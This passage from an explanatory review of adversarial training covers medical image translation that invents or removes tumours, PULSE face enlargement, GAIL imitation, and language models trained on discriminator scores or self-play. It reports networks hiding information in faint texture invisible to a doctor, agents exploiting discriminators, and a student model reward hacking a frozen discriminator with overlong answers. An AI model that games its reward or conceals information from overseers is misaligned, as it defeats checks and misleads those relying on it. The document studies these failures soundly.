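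The researchers could also make the second network produce any aerial photograph they chose by making a tiny change to almost any map. The change needed shrank as training went on, so the second network was becoming more sensitive to such signals. Nobody programmed the networks to hide information. They learned to do it because both train to lower the cycle loss, and gradient descent reinforces any signal that lowers it, whether or not people can see it.

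In the hospital example, the first network could therefore draw a healthy brain and encode the tumour in faint texture. The second network would use that texture to restore the original scan, but a doctor looking at the first network's picture would see no tumour. Chu and colleagues suggested adding an extra channel to the map for the leftover information, so that the network would not have to hide it in the picture, but they left this for later work.

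### Tumours added and removed

The hospital example assumed that tumours were equally common in both collections. Suppose instead that 80% of the target scans show a tumour. A faithful translator still draws tumours in 50% of its outputs, so the best discriminator returns 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.5) = 0.62 for a scan with a tumour and 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.5) = 0.29 for a scan without one. The generator lowers its loss by adding tumours. To match the target collection exactly, it has to add one to at least 30 of every 100 scans.

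Cohen, Luck and Honari (2018), in *Distribution Matching Losses Can Hallucinate Features in Medical Image Translation*, tested this with 1,700 image slices from a synthetic collection of brain MRI scans, half of them with tumours. Each slice came as both a Flair and a T1 image, two kinds of MRI in which the same tissue looks different. The task was to turn Flair images into T1 images. They used 1,400 slices for training and held back 300, of which 53% had tumours.

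They compared three methods:

- CycleGAN trained on unmatched images. Half of its Flair images always had tumours, while the share among its T1 images ranged from 0% to 100% in eleven settings.
- A conditional GAN trained on matched pairs. Its discriminator saw the Flair image together with the real or generated T1 image.
- A network without a discriminator, also trained on matched pairs, which only minimised the absolute difference between its pixels and those of the true T1 image. This is called an L1 loss.

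The two paired methods used the same eleven settings for the share of images with tumours, but that share was always equal in the Flair and T1 images. The experiment produced 33 trained models in total. A small classifier with 80% accuracy, rather than a doctor, labelled each translated image as containing a tumour or not.

With CycleGAN, the classifier found more tumours in the translated images as the share of tumours in the T1 collection rose. The model trained on only healthy T1 images removed tumours from images of patients who had them, and the one trained on only diseased T1 images added tumours to images of healthy patients. The conditional GAN gave steadier diagnoses, but its pixel error still changed with the share of tumours, and in the sample images the tumours grew as the share rose. The L1 network was the least affected, and failed badly only when it had to translate tumours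 after training without any. It could translate healthy slices even when trained only on diseased ones, which Cohen and colleagues attribute to the healthy tissue around every tumour.

Cohen and colleagues call their example a caricature, and few hospitals would collect only healthy or only diseased scans. The comparison also favours the paired methods, which did not have to match a balanced source to an unbalanced target. But classifier errors probably don't explain CycleGAN's steady trend, since the same classifier evaluated every model. The researchers concluded that doctors should not interpret such images without tools to verify the translation, but they did not object to using the images as extra training data for another network.

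*Revolutionizing Brain Tumor Imaging* (2025) reports a milder version of the problem in CycleGAN models. The models use ordinary MRI to predict maps of fractional anisotropy, which measures how directionally water moves in tissue. The predictions were closer to the true maps for healthy brains than for brains with tumours. Within the diseased brains, however, they were more accurate in the tumour than elsewhere, so the tumours themselves may not have caused the difference.

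### A sharp face for a blurred photograph

Checking an output against its input doesn't guarantee a correct answer when the input contains too little information. *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool that turns a blurred face into a sharp one. It can enlarge a picture from 16 by 16 pixels to 1,024 by 1,024, which is 4,096 output pixels for every input pixel. A great many different faces shrink to the same small picture.

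Older methods train a network to minimise the squared difference from the true face, so the network produces an average of all the faces that fit the input. Suppose a pixel is black (0) in half of these faces and white (1) in the other half. The best single guess is a grey of 0.5, with a squared error of 0.25. Picking black or white at random looks sharper but gives an average squared error of 0.5. Someone who wants a realistic picture therefore has to accept a larger error on average.

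PULSE searches the random inputs of an already trained StyleGAN for a face that, when shrunk, matches the blurred picture. It doesn't compare that face with the true one. Forty people rated such faces 3.60 out of 5 on average, close to the 3.74 they gave real photographs. At the largest size, the artificial faces scored better than the real ones on an automatic rating of naturalness (2.47 against 3.90, where lower is better). Neither rating measures whether the face belongs to the person in the photograph.

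The tool often produced a face that clearly wasn't the person in the picture. Given a pixelated but recognisable picture of Barack Obama, it produced a white man. According to Vice's *This image of a white Barack Obama is AI's racial bias problem*, the research engineer Robert Osazuwa Ness also got white women from pictures of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and Lucy Liu.

The AI researcher Yann LeCun blamed the training data. Timnit Gebru, who studies the ethics of AI, objected that fairness is about society as well as datasets. According to VentureBeat's *A deep learning pioneer's teachable moment on AI bias*, LeCun then said he meant that data alone caused the bias in this case, not in general. The artist Mario Klingemann blamed the search method. In a press report collected by the AI Incident Database, he said he had obtained more non-white faces from the same StyleGAN and picture of Obama by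 starting the search from different random points.

Menon and colleagues tried this too, and reported that neither adding starting points nor changing the search region seemed to help. The search found a matching face for 79.2% of pictures of Black people, 83.4% for white people and 90.2% for Latino people, a variation they judged too small to be the main cause. They attributed the problem mainly to StyleGAN, citing a study in which 72.6% of StyleGAN's faces were white and 10.1% were Black. Their tests are broader than Klingemann's, which used a single picture, but they give no figures for the test of extra starting points, which contradicts him.

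The search method can also amplify bias in the data. If a blurred picture fitted white and Black faces equally well, a search that drew faces in the proportions StyleGAN generates them would return a white face about seven times as often as a Black one. A search that always returned the most common type would return a white face every time. More balanced training data would reduce the bias, but the tool would still present one guess among many as if it were the answer.

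### How often models invent structures

Few studies count invented structures. *HalluGen* (2025) notes that standard measures of similarity to a reference image often give high scores to images with invented content. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, therefore compared small patches instead of whole images.

The researchers' method compares each patch of a restored scan with the same patch of a full-quality reference scan. It splits both into components, from coarse shapes to fine texture, and finds the level of detail at which they stop matching. If that level is too coarse, it flags the patch. They set the limit using five images in which they had marked false features by hand, after consulting a medical officer.

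They applied this to two GANs that enlarge CT scans by a factor of four. In one mistake they show, a GAN turned a single loop of bowel into two.

| Model | Patches flagged in smooth scans | Patches flagged in sharp scans |
|---|---|---|
| Standard GAN | 3.7% | 6.5% |
| Wasserstein GAN with gradient penalty | 4.2% | 7.5% |

Each figure comes from about 12,000 patches, but they all show the same patient, who also supplied the five marked images. A flag marks only a possible invented feature, and the method missed some that the researchers could see. They attribute the standard GAN's higher rate on sharp scans to its training on smooth ones. But the Wasserstein GAN also did worse on sharp scans, even though they say they trained it on them, so sharp scans may simply be harder to restore.

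Kc and colleagues also found invented structures in the output of a network without a discriminator and of a conventional reconstruction method, so adversarial training is one of several causes. Diffusion models also have this problem. *RODS* (2025) warns that diffusion models trained mainly on data from healthy patients may erase tumours or add lesions, and *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models* (2026) addresses errors such as six-fingered hands.

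The most direct comparison is *Perceptual Evaluation of GANs and Diffusion Models for Generating X-rays* (Schuit, Parra and Besa, 2025). Three radiologists looked at 160 real chest X-rays, 160 generated by a StyleGAN2 and 160 generated by a diffusion model. Each generated image was meant to show, or not to show, one of four conditions, and the radiologists judged whether it showed that condition.

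| Condition | Shown when requested: GAN | Diffusion | Real X-rays | Absent when requested: GAN | Diffusion | Real X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partly collapsed lung | 40% | 92% | 48% | 79% | 22% | 63% |
| Enlarged heart outline | 93% | 100% | 85% | 80% | 53% | 70% |
| Lung opacity | 7% | 27% | 42% | 93% | 62% | 93% |
| Fluid around the lung | 61% | 83% | 70% | 98% | 98% | 95% |

For real X-rays, the columns show how often the radiologists agreed with the existing label. Their agreement on lung opacity was low partly because opacity was hard to see in such small images.

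The diffusion model more often drew unrequested conditions, while the GAN more often left out requested ones. This doesn't establish that diffusion models add unrequested conditions more often in general. The GAN images came from a separate model for each condition, whereas the diffusion model followed text prompts such as "No pleural effusion", and the study tried only one style of prompt. Each percentage was also based on only about 20 images, with three readers.

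Other comparisons give mixed results. Sarmad, Kampffmeyer and Salberg (2025), in *DiffFuSR*, sharpened satellite images with a diffusion model and report that it invented less detail than the alternatives, which included a GAN, but that another diffusion model was prone to inventing detail in complex scenes. *Deep Learning-Enabled Virtual Multiplexed Immunostaining of Label-Free Tissue for Vascular Invasion Assessment* uses a conditional GAN to colour microscope images of tissue as a chemical stain would. The researchers had seen no systematic advantage from diffusion models in earlier work, and argue that models with stronger assumptions about what images look like are at greater risk of inventing detail. That is a plausible reason for choosing a GAN, but it is an argument rather than a measured result.

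The amount of missing input probably matters more than the type of model. *VS-DDPM* (2026) used a diffusion model to replace one missing type of MRI scan when the others were available. A program that outlines tumours scored only 4.5% lower with the artificial scan than with the full set of real scans, but an average score can hide a serious mistake in a single patient.

### Remedies and the supervision they need

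Matched pairs are the most direct remedy. A discriminator that receives both the source scan and its translation can reject the swap in the hospital example, because no real pair combines a healthy source with a diseased target. But someone has to scan each patient twice and align the images, which is supervision even if nobody writes a label. Pairs for enlarging images are much easier to make, since a program can shrink existing scans.

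Paired training images reduce the problem without removing it. The standard GAN that Kc and colleagues tested was trained on pairs, and its loss combined a squared pixel error with a discriminator term weighted at only 0.001. Another conditional GAN, described in *H&E-Referenced Multiplex Immunofluorescence Interpretation in TMA Cores*, was trained on 5,845 aligned pairs of tissue images and still drew faint tissue fragments in blank areas. The researchers suspect that it had picked up weak background light in the input.

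Losses that tie the output to the input can work without paired examples, but they only rule out errors that contradict the input. For example, the white face that PULSE produced from a blurred picture of Obama matched that picture. In medical scanning, a stricter version stops the network from changing anything the scanner measured. Granstedt and colleagues point out that this also prevents the network from removing measurement noise, and the network still has to fill in whatever the scanner did not measure. A loss based on meaning may help more. *Hallucination Score* (2025) reports that training image enlargers to preserve features related to an image's content reduced invented detail without making the pictures look worse.

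An uncertainty map would mark the parts of an image that a doctor shouldn't trust. One way to make one is to produce many outputs for the same input and mark where they differ. This needs no labels, but it fails if the generator always makes the same mistake. The translator that swaps healthy and diseased would produce the same wrong output every time, and the map for a generator that had lost variety would show too little uncertainty.

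Another approach maps the features that come from the network's training rather than from the patient's measurements. Kc and colleagues note that making these maps requires a detailed mathematical description of the scanner, which developers may not have, and a threshold chosen for each application. Granstedt and colleagues mention the maps in their review of remedies but give no error rates for them, and conclude that no existing method prevents hallucinations.

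A discriminator's score can't identify images that look realistic but are wrong for the patient. *Scalable, trustworthy generative model for virtual multi-staining from H&E whole slide images* uses variation in a discriminator's scores to exclude blank or badly degraded tissue images before translation. That is sensible because such images look unusual, but a realistic tumour in the image of a patient who doesn't have one would not.

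Experts can't reliably find the errors by looking either. In Schuit and colleagues' study, radiologists correctly picked the artificial X-ray from a pair 50.4% of the time, no better than guessing. The two less experienced radiologists sometimes mistook pacemakers and catheters in real X-rays for signs of a fake.

Expert reading is more informative when the correct answer is known. *ViT-Stain* compared a panel's agreed diagnosis with those of three specialists who examined real and artificially stained skin tissue without knowing which was which. The patch comparison by Kc and colleagues needs a full-quality scan of the same patient as its reference. Both methods can test a system before a hospital uses it, but neither can check a new patient's image without a reference. They also require the expert diagnoses or complete scans that the generator was supposed to make unnecessary.

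## Agents and language models trained on a discriminator's score

An image generator learns from a gradient that the training program traces back through the pixels. Words provide no such gradient, and a robot's actions usually don't either, because they pass through the physical world or a simulator. The program can still use the discriminator's score for each attempt as a reward, and make high-scoring behaviour more likely. This is reinforcement learning in which a network learns the reward instead of a person writing it.

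A reward gives an agent less information than a gradient gives an image generator. The gradient shows how to change each pixel to raise the score, while the reward is only a number for each thing the agent did, so the agent needs many attempts. As with the medical scans, a high score means that the output resembles the examples, but it may still be wrong. Reinforcement learning makes this problem worse because it searches for anything that raises the score, including ways to exploit the discriminator's mistakes.

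### Imitating an expert

In *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Ho and Ermon (2016) trained simulated robots from recorded demonstrations. The simplest way to do this is behavioural cloning, which treats each of the expert's decisions as a labelled example. A cloned agent's small errors lead it into situations that the expert never met, where it has no examples to follow, so the errors compound. Inverse reinforcement learning avoids this by looking for a reward function that would explain the expert's behaviour, but many versions need a great deal of computation because they run reinforcement learning repeatedly inside a larger loop.

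Ho and Ermon's method, known as GAIL, replaces that loop with short alternating steps:

1. An expert performs the task a few times. The program records each state s, such as the positions and speeds of the joints, together with the action a that the expert took.
2. The agent acts in the simulator, and the program records its states and actions in the same way. The network that chooses the agent's actions is its policy.
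3. The discriminator takes a training step toward high values of D(s, a) for the agent's pairs and low values for the expert's. (For images the convention is the reverse, and a high value means "real".)
4. Each of the agent's pairs earns a reward of −log D(s, a). If the discriminator gives a probability of 0.9 that the pair came from the agent, the reward is 0.11. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30.
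5. For each action, the program adds up the rewards that followed, counting later ones slightly less, and shifts the policy toward the actions with the higher totals. A limit on the size of the shift protects the policy from noisy estimates.

Steps 2 to 5 then repeat. The discriminator raises the following quantity and the policy lowers it:

E over the agent's pairs[log D(s, a)] + E over the expert's pairs[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH

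H measures how random the agent's actions are, and its weight λ was zero for every task except one. If the discriminator is optimal, the first two terms measure the Jensen-Shannon divergence, as in the 2014 theorem, here between how often each pair of state and action occurs for the agent and for the expert. Only one policy can produce a given set of frequencies, so an agent that matched the expert's exactly would follow the same policy.

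The table shows results with the smallest number of demonstrations tried on each task. Each demonstration contained about 50 pairs. The scores are each task's true rewards, which the agents never received in training. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Demonstrations | Interactions with the simulator | Behavioural cloning | GAIL | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 4 | 25 million | −494 | 4,516 | 4,463 |
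| Hopper | 4 | 25 million | 51 | 3,614 | 3,571 |
| Walker | 4 | 25 million | 32 | 4,878 | 6,717 |
| Ant | 4 | 25 million | 1,612 | 3,187 | 4,228 |
| Humanoid | 80 | 75 million | 1,397 | 10,201 | 9,575 |
| Reacher | 4 | 10 million | −11 | −67 | −4 |

About 200 recorded decisions were enough for the half-cheetah and the hopper to match their experts, but each agent needed to make 25 million decisions of its own in practice. Ho and Ermon acknowledge that the experts had needed a comparable number to learn from the true reward. The demonstrations therefore replaced the reward function but did not reduce the amount of practice. A physical robot making 20 decisions per second would need about two weeks of continuous practice to make that many.

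Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, is the exception. With four demonstrations, GAIL did worse than random actions, which scored −43. Cloning did better than GAIL with both four and 18 demonstrations. The tests were also easy in one respect, because the demonstrations came from programs that had learned from the true reward, and people would probably be less consistent. For the running tasks, the published spreads come from repeated attempts by a trained policy, so they don't show how much results vary between training runs.

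### What an agent can exploit

A discriminator learns to use any difference between the two sets of examples, whether or not it matters to the task. Suppose a robot is learning to put cups on a shelf, and the gripper ends up half open in every demonstration. The discriminator may come to rely on the gripper's position, because the position of the robot's own gripper varies widely early in training. The robot can then earn a good reward by holding its gripper half open with the cup still on the table. Accidental regularities like this are common when there are only a few demonstrations.

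One remedy is to hide irrelevant features from the discriminator. *A Survey of Deep Network Solutions for Learning Control in Robotics* (2016) describes an extension of GAIL for demonstrations that the agent sees from a third-person viewpoint. The extension uses the idea behind domain-adversarial networks to learn features that don't reveal whose viewpoint an observation came from. The developers must know in advance which difference is irrelevant, and while they could plan for a change of camera, they probably wouldn't think of the gripper.

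GAIL's reward formula can encourage an agent to take longer than it needs to, because −log D is always positive and every extra step adds reward. Without a discount on later rewards, a car that reaches the top of a hill in 100 steps, driving so much like the expert that D is 0.5, earns 100 × 0.69 = 69. A car that dawdles for 200 steps earns 200 × 0.51 = 102, even if the discriminator correctly rates it as more likely to be the agent, with D at 0.6. This incentive doesn't always slow agents down much. In Ho and Ermon's own hill-climbing task, they finished almost as fast as the expert. A discriminator that keeps learning can push D for dawdling close to 1, which brings the reward for each step close to zero.

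### Imitating a stronger language model

One documented case of exploitation involves a language model. In *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained small open models (the students) to imitate OpenAI's commercial model GPT-5-Chat (the teacher). Outsiders can read GPT-5-Chat's answers but not the probabilities behind them. The usual approach is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, which *SODA* (2026), a paper on the same problem, describes as simple, stable and widely adopted. However, the student is then trained only on the teacher's text and gets no feedback on the text it generates.

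Chi and colleagues' method is called GAD. The student is the generator, and the discriminator is a copy of the student that outputs a single score instead of text. For each prompt, the discriminator trains to score the teacher's answer above the student's by lowering

−log σ(D(teacher's answer) − D(student's answer)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t))

If the teacher's answer scores 2 and the student's 0.5, the loss is 0.20. With the scores the other way round it is 1.70.

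The student generates eight answers to each prompt, and the discriminator's scores serve as rewards. The program subtracts the average of the eight scores from each score and divides by their standard deviation, a procedure called GRPO. For example, four answers with scores of 0.5, 1, 1 and 1.5 would get −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Scores of 5, 10, 10 and 15 would give the same result, so only the relative differences matter.

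The training data was 200,000 prompts from real chats, with GPT-5-Chat's answers. Nobody rated or labelled anything for the training. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, scored the trained students by comparing their answers with its own. GAD raised the score of a student with 14 billion parameters from 50.0 to 52.1. Ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 50.6, and the teacher scored 51.7. On three other sets of prompts, fine-tuning left this student's score unchanged or lowered it, while GAD raised it by 1.3 to 1.7 points. Human judges also preferred GAD's answers in most comparisons.

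The balance between the two networks mattered here, as it does for images. GAD begins with a warm-up in which the student learns from the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to tell the student's answers from the teacher's. For a student with 7 billion parameters, leaving out the discriminator's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.0, slightly below the score from ordinary fine-tuning. Pairing a 3-billion-parameter student with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator lowered the student's score from 48.9 to 47.8.

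Chi and colleagues then tested what happens if the discriminator stops learning. They trained one on the output of a fixed student, froze it, and used its score as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting the discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), close to the maximum of 1,536. The teacher's answers averaged 329 tokens on the main test set. Raising a reward in ways its designers did not intend is called reward hacking. They saw no such growth in length when the discriminator kept learning.

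The comparison is convincing for the frozen discriminator but less so for the updated one. GAD's 14-billion-parameter student wrote 439 tokens on average, a third more than its teacher and more than the 322 it had written before training. Chi and colleagues chose which saved copy of each student to report partly by whether its answers had an acceptable length, which would hide a mild form of the same problem. GPT-4o was also told to consider the level of detail, so longer answers may have earned higher marks and contributed to the student's small lead over its teacher.

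### A fixed target or a moving one

The mathematics of the best possible discriminator explains both outcomes. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that its score for an answer is

log(teacher's probability / student's probability) + a constant for the prompt

An image discriminator also estimates this ratio. In the paper's example, there are two kinds of answer, A and B, and the teacher gives A 80% of the time. If the student gives A only 20% of the time, the reward for A exceeds the reward for B by log(0.8 / 0.2) − log(0.2 / 0.8) = 2.77. The table extends the example to later stages of training. In the last column, half of the student answers shown to the discriminator come from earlier students that gave A half of the time.

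| Student gives A | Gap in favour of A: frozen at the start | Updated on current answers | Updated on current and past answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 2.77 | 2.01 |
| 50% | 2.77 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 80% | 2.77 | 0 | 0.77 |
| 95% | 2.77 | −1.56 | 0.42 |

A frozen discriminator gives the student a steady target, but its scores favour A just as strongly after the student has matched the teacher as before. The reward doesn't limit how often the student gives A, so only an outside restraint, such as a penalty for drifting away from the original model, can keep the student from giving it every time. Chi and colleagues observed roughly this pattern, with longer answers as A.

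The updated discriminator withdraws the reward when the student reaches 80% and reverses it when the student overshoots. But the target moves after every update, so the two networks can keep reacting to each other's changes, as the players do in the xy game. GRPO adds to this problem because it divides by the spread of the scores. With only two kinds of answer, the student gets an equally strong push whether the gap between their scores is 2.77 or 0.1, until the gap changes sign.

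*Beyond SFT-to-RL* (2026) lets the reward change during training, because a fixed reward becomes outdated as the model changes. It trains two discriminators on only the model's current answers. Ma and colleagues think these answers are too narrow a sample. For example, a student might stop inventing facts and start refusing to answer. The discriminator would then no longer be trained on invented facts and could stop penalising them. They therefore fill half of each discriminator batch with answers from recent versions of the student, each still paired with its prompt and the teacher's answer. The student learns only from its new answers.

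Using past answers also introduces an error. In the bottom row of the table, the last column still favours A even though the student already gives it too often. Ma and colleagues limit this error by continually replacing the stored answers with newer ones. When they prove that the stored answers make the reward more accurate, they simply assume that this error is smaller than the noise the stored answers remove.

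In experiments that reused GAD's data, training with stored answers improved results by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points over training on current answers alone. The discriminator's accuracy fell below chance once instead of six times. When accuracy is below chance, the discriminator scores the student's answer above the teacher's more often than not, so the reward can mislead the student. The quality gains are modest and were again judged by language models, so the steadier discriminator is more direct evidence that storing answers helps.

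### Learning to reason from expert answers

Language models have recently improved at mathematics and programming largely through reinforcement learning with a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. No such program exists for an essay or a poem. In *Escaping the Verifier*, Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025) proposed RARO, a method that trains on expert answers instead.

A single language model acts as both policy and critic. As the policy, it reasons about a question and writes an answer. As the critic, it receives the question and two answers in unknown order, one from the expert and one from the policy. It reasons about them, then either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie.

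| Critic's decision | Reward for the critic | Reward for the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Picks the policy's answer | 0 | 1 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |

A critic that is right with probability p receives an average reward of p by choosing, so declaring a tie gives it a higher reward whenever p is below 0.55. The tie option is useful once the policy is good, because a forced choice would then be essentially random and make the policy's reward very noisy. After about 150 steps, the critic declared a tie around 70% of the time.

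Cai and colleagues tested RARO on two tasks that have verifiers, which they withheld from its training. This is a strong design because a policy that had only learned to fool its critic would do badly when its answers were verified. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24. For example, 19, 11, 48 and 6 can be combined as 48 / (19 − (11 + 6)). DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 general mathematics problems.

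| Task | Model parameters | Fine-tuning on expert answers | Best other method without a verifier | RARO | Reinforcement learning with a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 40.7% | 40.4% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 1.5 billion | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
| DeepMath, accuracy | 7 billion | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, wins against the expert's poem | 7 billion | 5.9% | 5.1% | 25.0% | none exists |

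Training with the critic worked nearly as well as training with the verifier on Countdown, where answers are easy to check. It recovered much less of the verifier's benefit on DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as solving the problem. On Countdown, RARO also needed more training steps than training with the verifier did. RARO saves the work of writing a verifier, but it still requires an expert answer to every question. GPT-5 supplied these answers for Countdown. The poetry task used about 40,000 published poems, and GPT-5 wrote prompts to match them. The 25% figure for poetry also comes from GPT-5's judgments of another language model's poems.

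Keeping old answers was essential here too. RARO draws half of the critic's examples from a store of all the policy's past answers. Without that store, the critic's reward swung violently after about 300 steps, because the policy cycled through tricks that the critic could no longer detect. The critic eventually judged every comparison a tie, and learning stopped. The small model's accuracy on DeepMath was 35.4%, no better than fine-tuning. On poetry, the rewards oscillated even with the store, although quality rose overall. Cai and colleagues are unsure how much of the oscillation is harmful and how much occurs because many styles of poem are equally good.

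### Combining the score with an answer check

When a verifier is available, a discriminator can supplement its reward. In *Generative Adversarial Reasoner*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2025) divided each chain of mathematical reasoning into slices of up to about 320 tokens. A second language model, the discriminator, judged whether each slice was sound. The reasoner received 1 for a correct final answer or 0 for a wrong one, plus the share of slices judged sound. The discriminator was rewarded for distinguishing the reasoner's slices from those of a reference solution, and for verdicts that agreed with whether the final answer was correct.

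Their experiments include another test of freezing. The scores are percentages of correct answers on two years of AIME, an American mathematics competition.

| Training | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| Reward for the final answer only | 56.3 | 40.7 |
| With an ordinary language model as a frozen critic | 56.7 | 40.4 |
| With a frozen discriminator tuned for judging slices | 58.6 | 42.0 |
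| With the same discriminator, updated during training | 61.3 | 44.3 |

Updating the discriminator added 2.7 points on one year's competition and 2.3 on the other's. Each gain is less than one problem out of 30, though the figures are averages over 30 runs. The frozen discriminator did no visible damage, unlike Chi and colleagues' frozen discriminator. This is probably because the reasoner also had to get the answer right, so it couldn't gain much by writing slices that only looked sound. Liu and colleagues warn that joint training can also go wrong if the discriminator becomes too lenient and the reasoning turns plausible but shallow.

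A discriminator can also strongly shape a model's style. Liu and colleagues trained one to distinguish the reasoning of Gemini, Google's model, from that of a second model, and used its score as a reward in training the second model, which never saw Gemini's text. Human experts could tell the two models' reasoning apart 82.3% of the time before this training and 55.9% afterwards. The reward would have encouraged resemblance to Gemini whether or not the reasoning was correct.

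*Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines the two signals more closely. Its discriminator compares a model's answers with ones that people wrote, but its score counts only if the answer has passed a verifier. The discriminator also trains only on passing answers, so it can't succeed just by spotting wrong ones, and it keeps a store of recent answers to prevent forgetting and cycling. An exploit could still spoil an answer's style, but it couldn't earn a reward for an answer that the verifier rejects. This protection works only for tasks with a verifier, which excludes poems and essays, where a learned reward is most useful.

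## Language models that write their own training tasks

GAD and RARO need someone to supply the questions and a teacher or an expert to answer each one. In a newer group of systems, a language model writes its own tasks and trains by solving them. A proposer writes each task, and a solver attempts it. Often a single network plays both roles, with a different instruction for each. Researchers call this self-play, a term from programs that learn a game by playing against themselves.

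The comparison between GANs and self-play is older than these systems. In the 2017 interview with Conn, Mallah said GANs were similar in a way to AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a champion at Go after practising against itself. Goodfellow said that GANs, like AlphaGo, get good results because they improve by playing a game against another AI. He traced self-play back to a checkers program that Arthur Samuel developed in 1959.

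In Go, the rules decide who has won, so a player can't win by exploiting a flawed judge. In a GAN, the discriminator is both opponent and judge, and it learns to judge from real examples. A proposer and a solver have neither the rules of a game nor real data to imitate. Their developers therefore need a reward that leads the proposer to write tasks of useful difficulty, and a way to decide whether an answer is correct. Of three systems from 2025, one checks answers with a program, one with a vote, and one with a reward model (a network trained to score answers).

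### Tasks that a program can check

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, built every task from a short Python program, an input and the resulting output. The solver has to work out whichever part is missing:

- In deduction, it gets the program and the input and predicts the output.
- In abduction, it gets the program and the output and looks for an input that produces it. If the program sorts a list and the output is 1, 2, 3, any ordering of those numbers is correct.
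- In induction, it gets several pairs of inputs and outputs with a short description, and writes a program. The program must also work on pairs that the solver has not seen.

For the first two types, the proposer writes a program and an input, and Python runs the program to find the output. For induction, the proposer writes new inputs and a description for an existing program. The system rejects programs that crash, return nothing, use packages that could damage the computer, or give different outputs on two runs. The correct answer therefore comes from running the program rather than from the model's prediction.

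A correct answer earns the solver 1. The proposer's reward depends on r, the share of the solver's attempts that succeed:

proposer's reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

If the solver gets 2 of 8 attempts right, r is 0.25 and the proposer earns 0.75. If it gets none right, the proposer earns 0, because the task may be impossible. The proposer also earns 0 if the solver gets every attempt right. Separate penalties discourage wrong answers and bad formatting.

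Zhao and colleagues say that this rewards moderate difficulty, but the formula gives its highest reward, 0.875, when the solver succeeds exactly once in eight attempts. The proposer can't guarantee that result. If the solver's chance of success is p, the average reward over eight attempts is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest when p is about 0.26; on harder tasks, the solver too often fails every attempt.

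Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, replaced this formula with 1 − 2|r − 0.5|, which gives the highest reward when the solver succeeds half the time.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Absolute Zero's reward | Reward that peaks at one half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

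The change lowered final accuracy by 2%, although earlier work had suggested that tasks solved about half the time give the strongest training signal. The exact shape of the reward seems to matter less than one might expect.

### What Absolute Zero gained

Zhao and colleagues started from several open models, including two 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, one of them specialised in code. They compared the results with those of models trained on problems that people had collected. The scores are average percentages over three code benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks.

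| Training | Starting model | Collected problems | Code | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Qwen2.5-7B | none | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | none | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| None | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | none | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
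| PRIME-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 484,000 | 37.2 | 45.8 | 41.5 |

Absolute Zero's overall score of 50.4 was the best in the comparison, 1.8 points above Open-Reasoner-Zero. That lead depended on the starting model, since Open-Reasoner-Zero was 1.8 points ahead when both began with the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Absolute Zero's gains in mathematics are still striking because all its training tasks were Python puzzles. Larger models gained more, with overall scores rising 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters and 13.2 at 14 billion. Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker model from Meta, gained 3.2 points, compared with 4.5 from a method that used collected problems.

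Training the proposer accounted for little of the improvement. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver, the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B's score rose from 39.8 to 45.4, and training both roles added another 1.4 points. Giving the proposer examples of earlier tasks, with an instruction to write something different, mattered more. Without those examples, the score fell from 46.8 to 43.8. Most of the benefit therefore came from practising on varied tasks with reliable answers rather than from the contest between the two roles.

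Chae and colleagues tested whether self-play lets a model solve problems that it couldn't solve before. They gave each model many attempts at a problem and counted it as solved if any attempt succeeded. A model that succeeds on 5% of attempts will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 100. With few attempts, Absolute Zero's models solved more problems than the models they were trained from. With many attempts, the starting models solved slightly more, though the difference was not statistically significant. Self-play had mainly made correct answers more frequent.

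They also argue mathematically that self-play can't produce solutions that the starting model gives zero probability. Taken literally, this rules out very little, because a language model gives almost any text at least a tiny probability. In practice, training can't reinforce an answer that never appears among the model's attempts. Their experiments covered only models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently.

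The "zero" in the system's name means that it was trained on no collected problems. But the starting models had already learned from a great deal of text and code, much of it written by people. Zhao and colleagues also chose the three task types, wrote the instructions for both roles, designed the rewards, listed the forbidden packages and used Python to produce the answers. They provided one example, a program that returns its input unchanged, but say that the system could have started without it.

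### Answers decided by a vote

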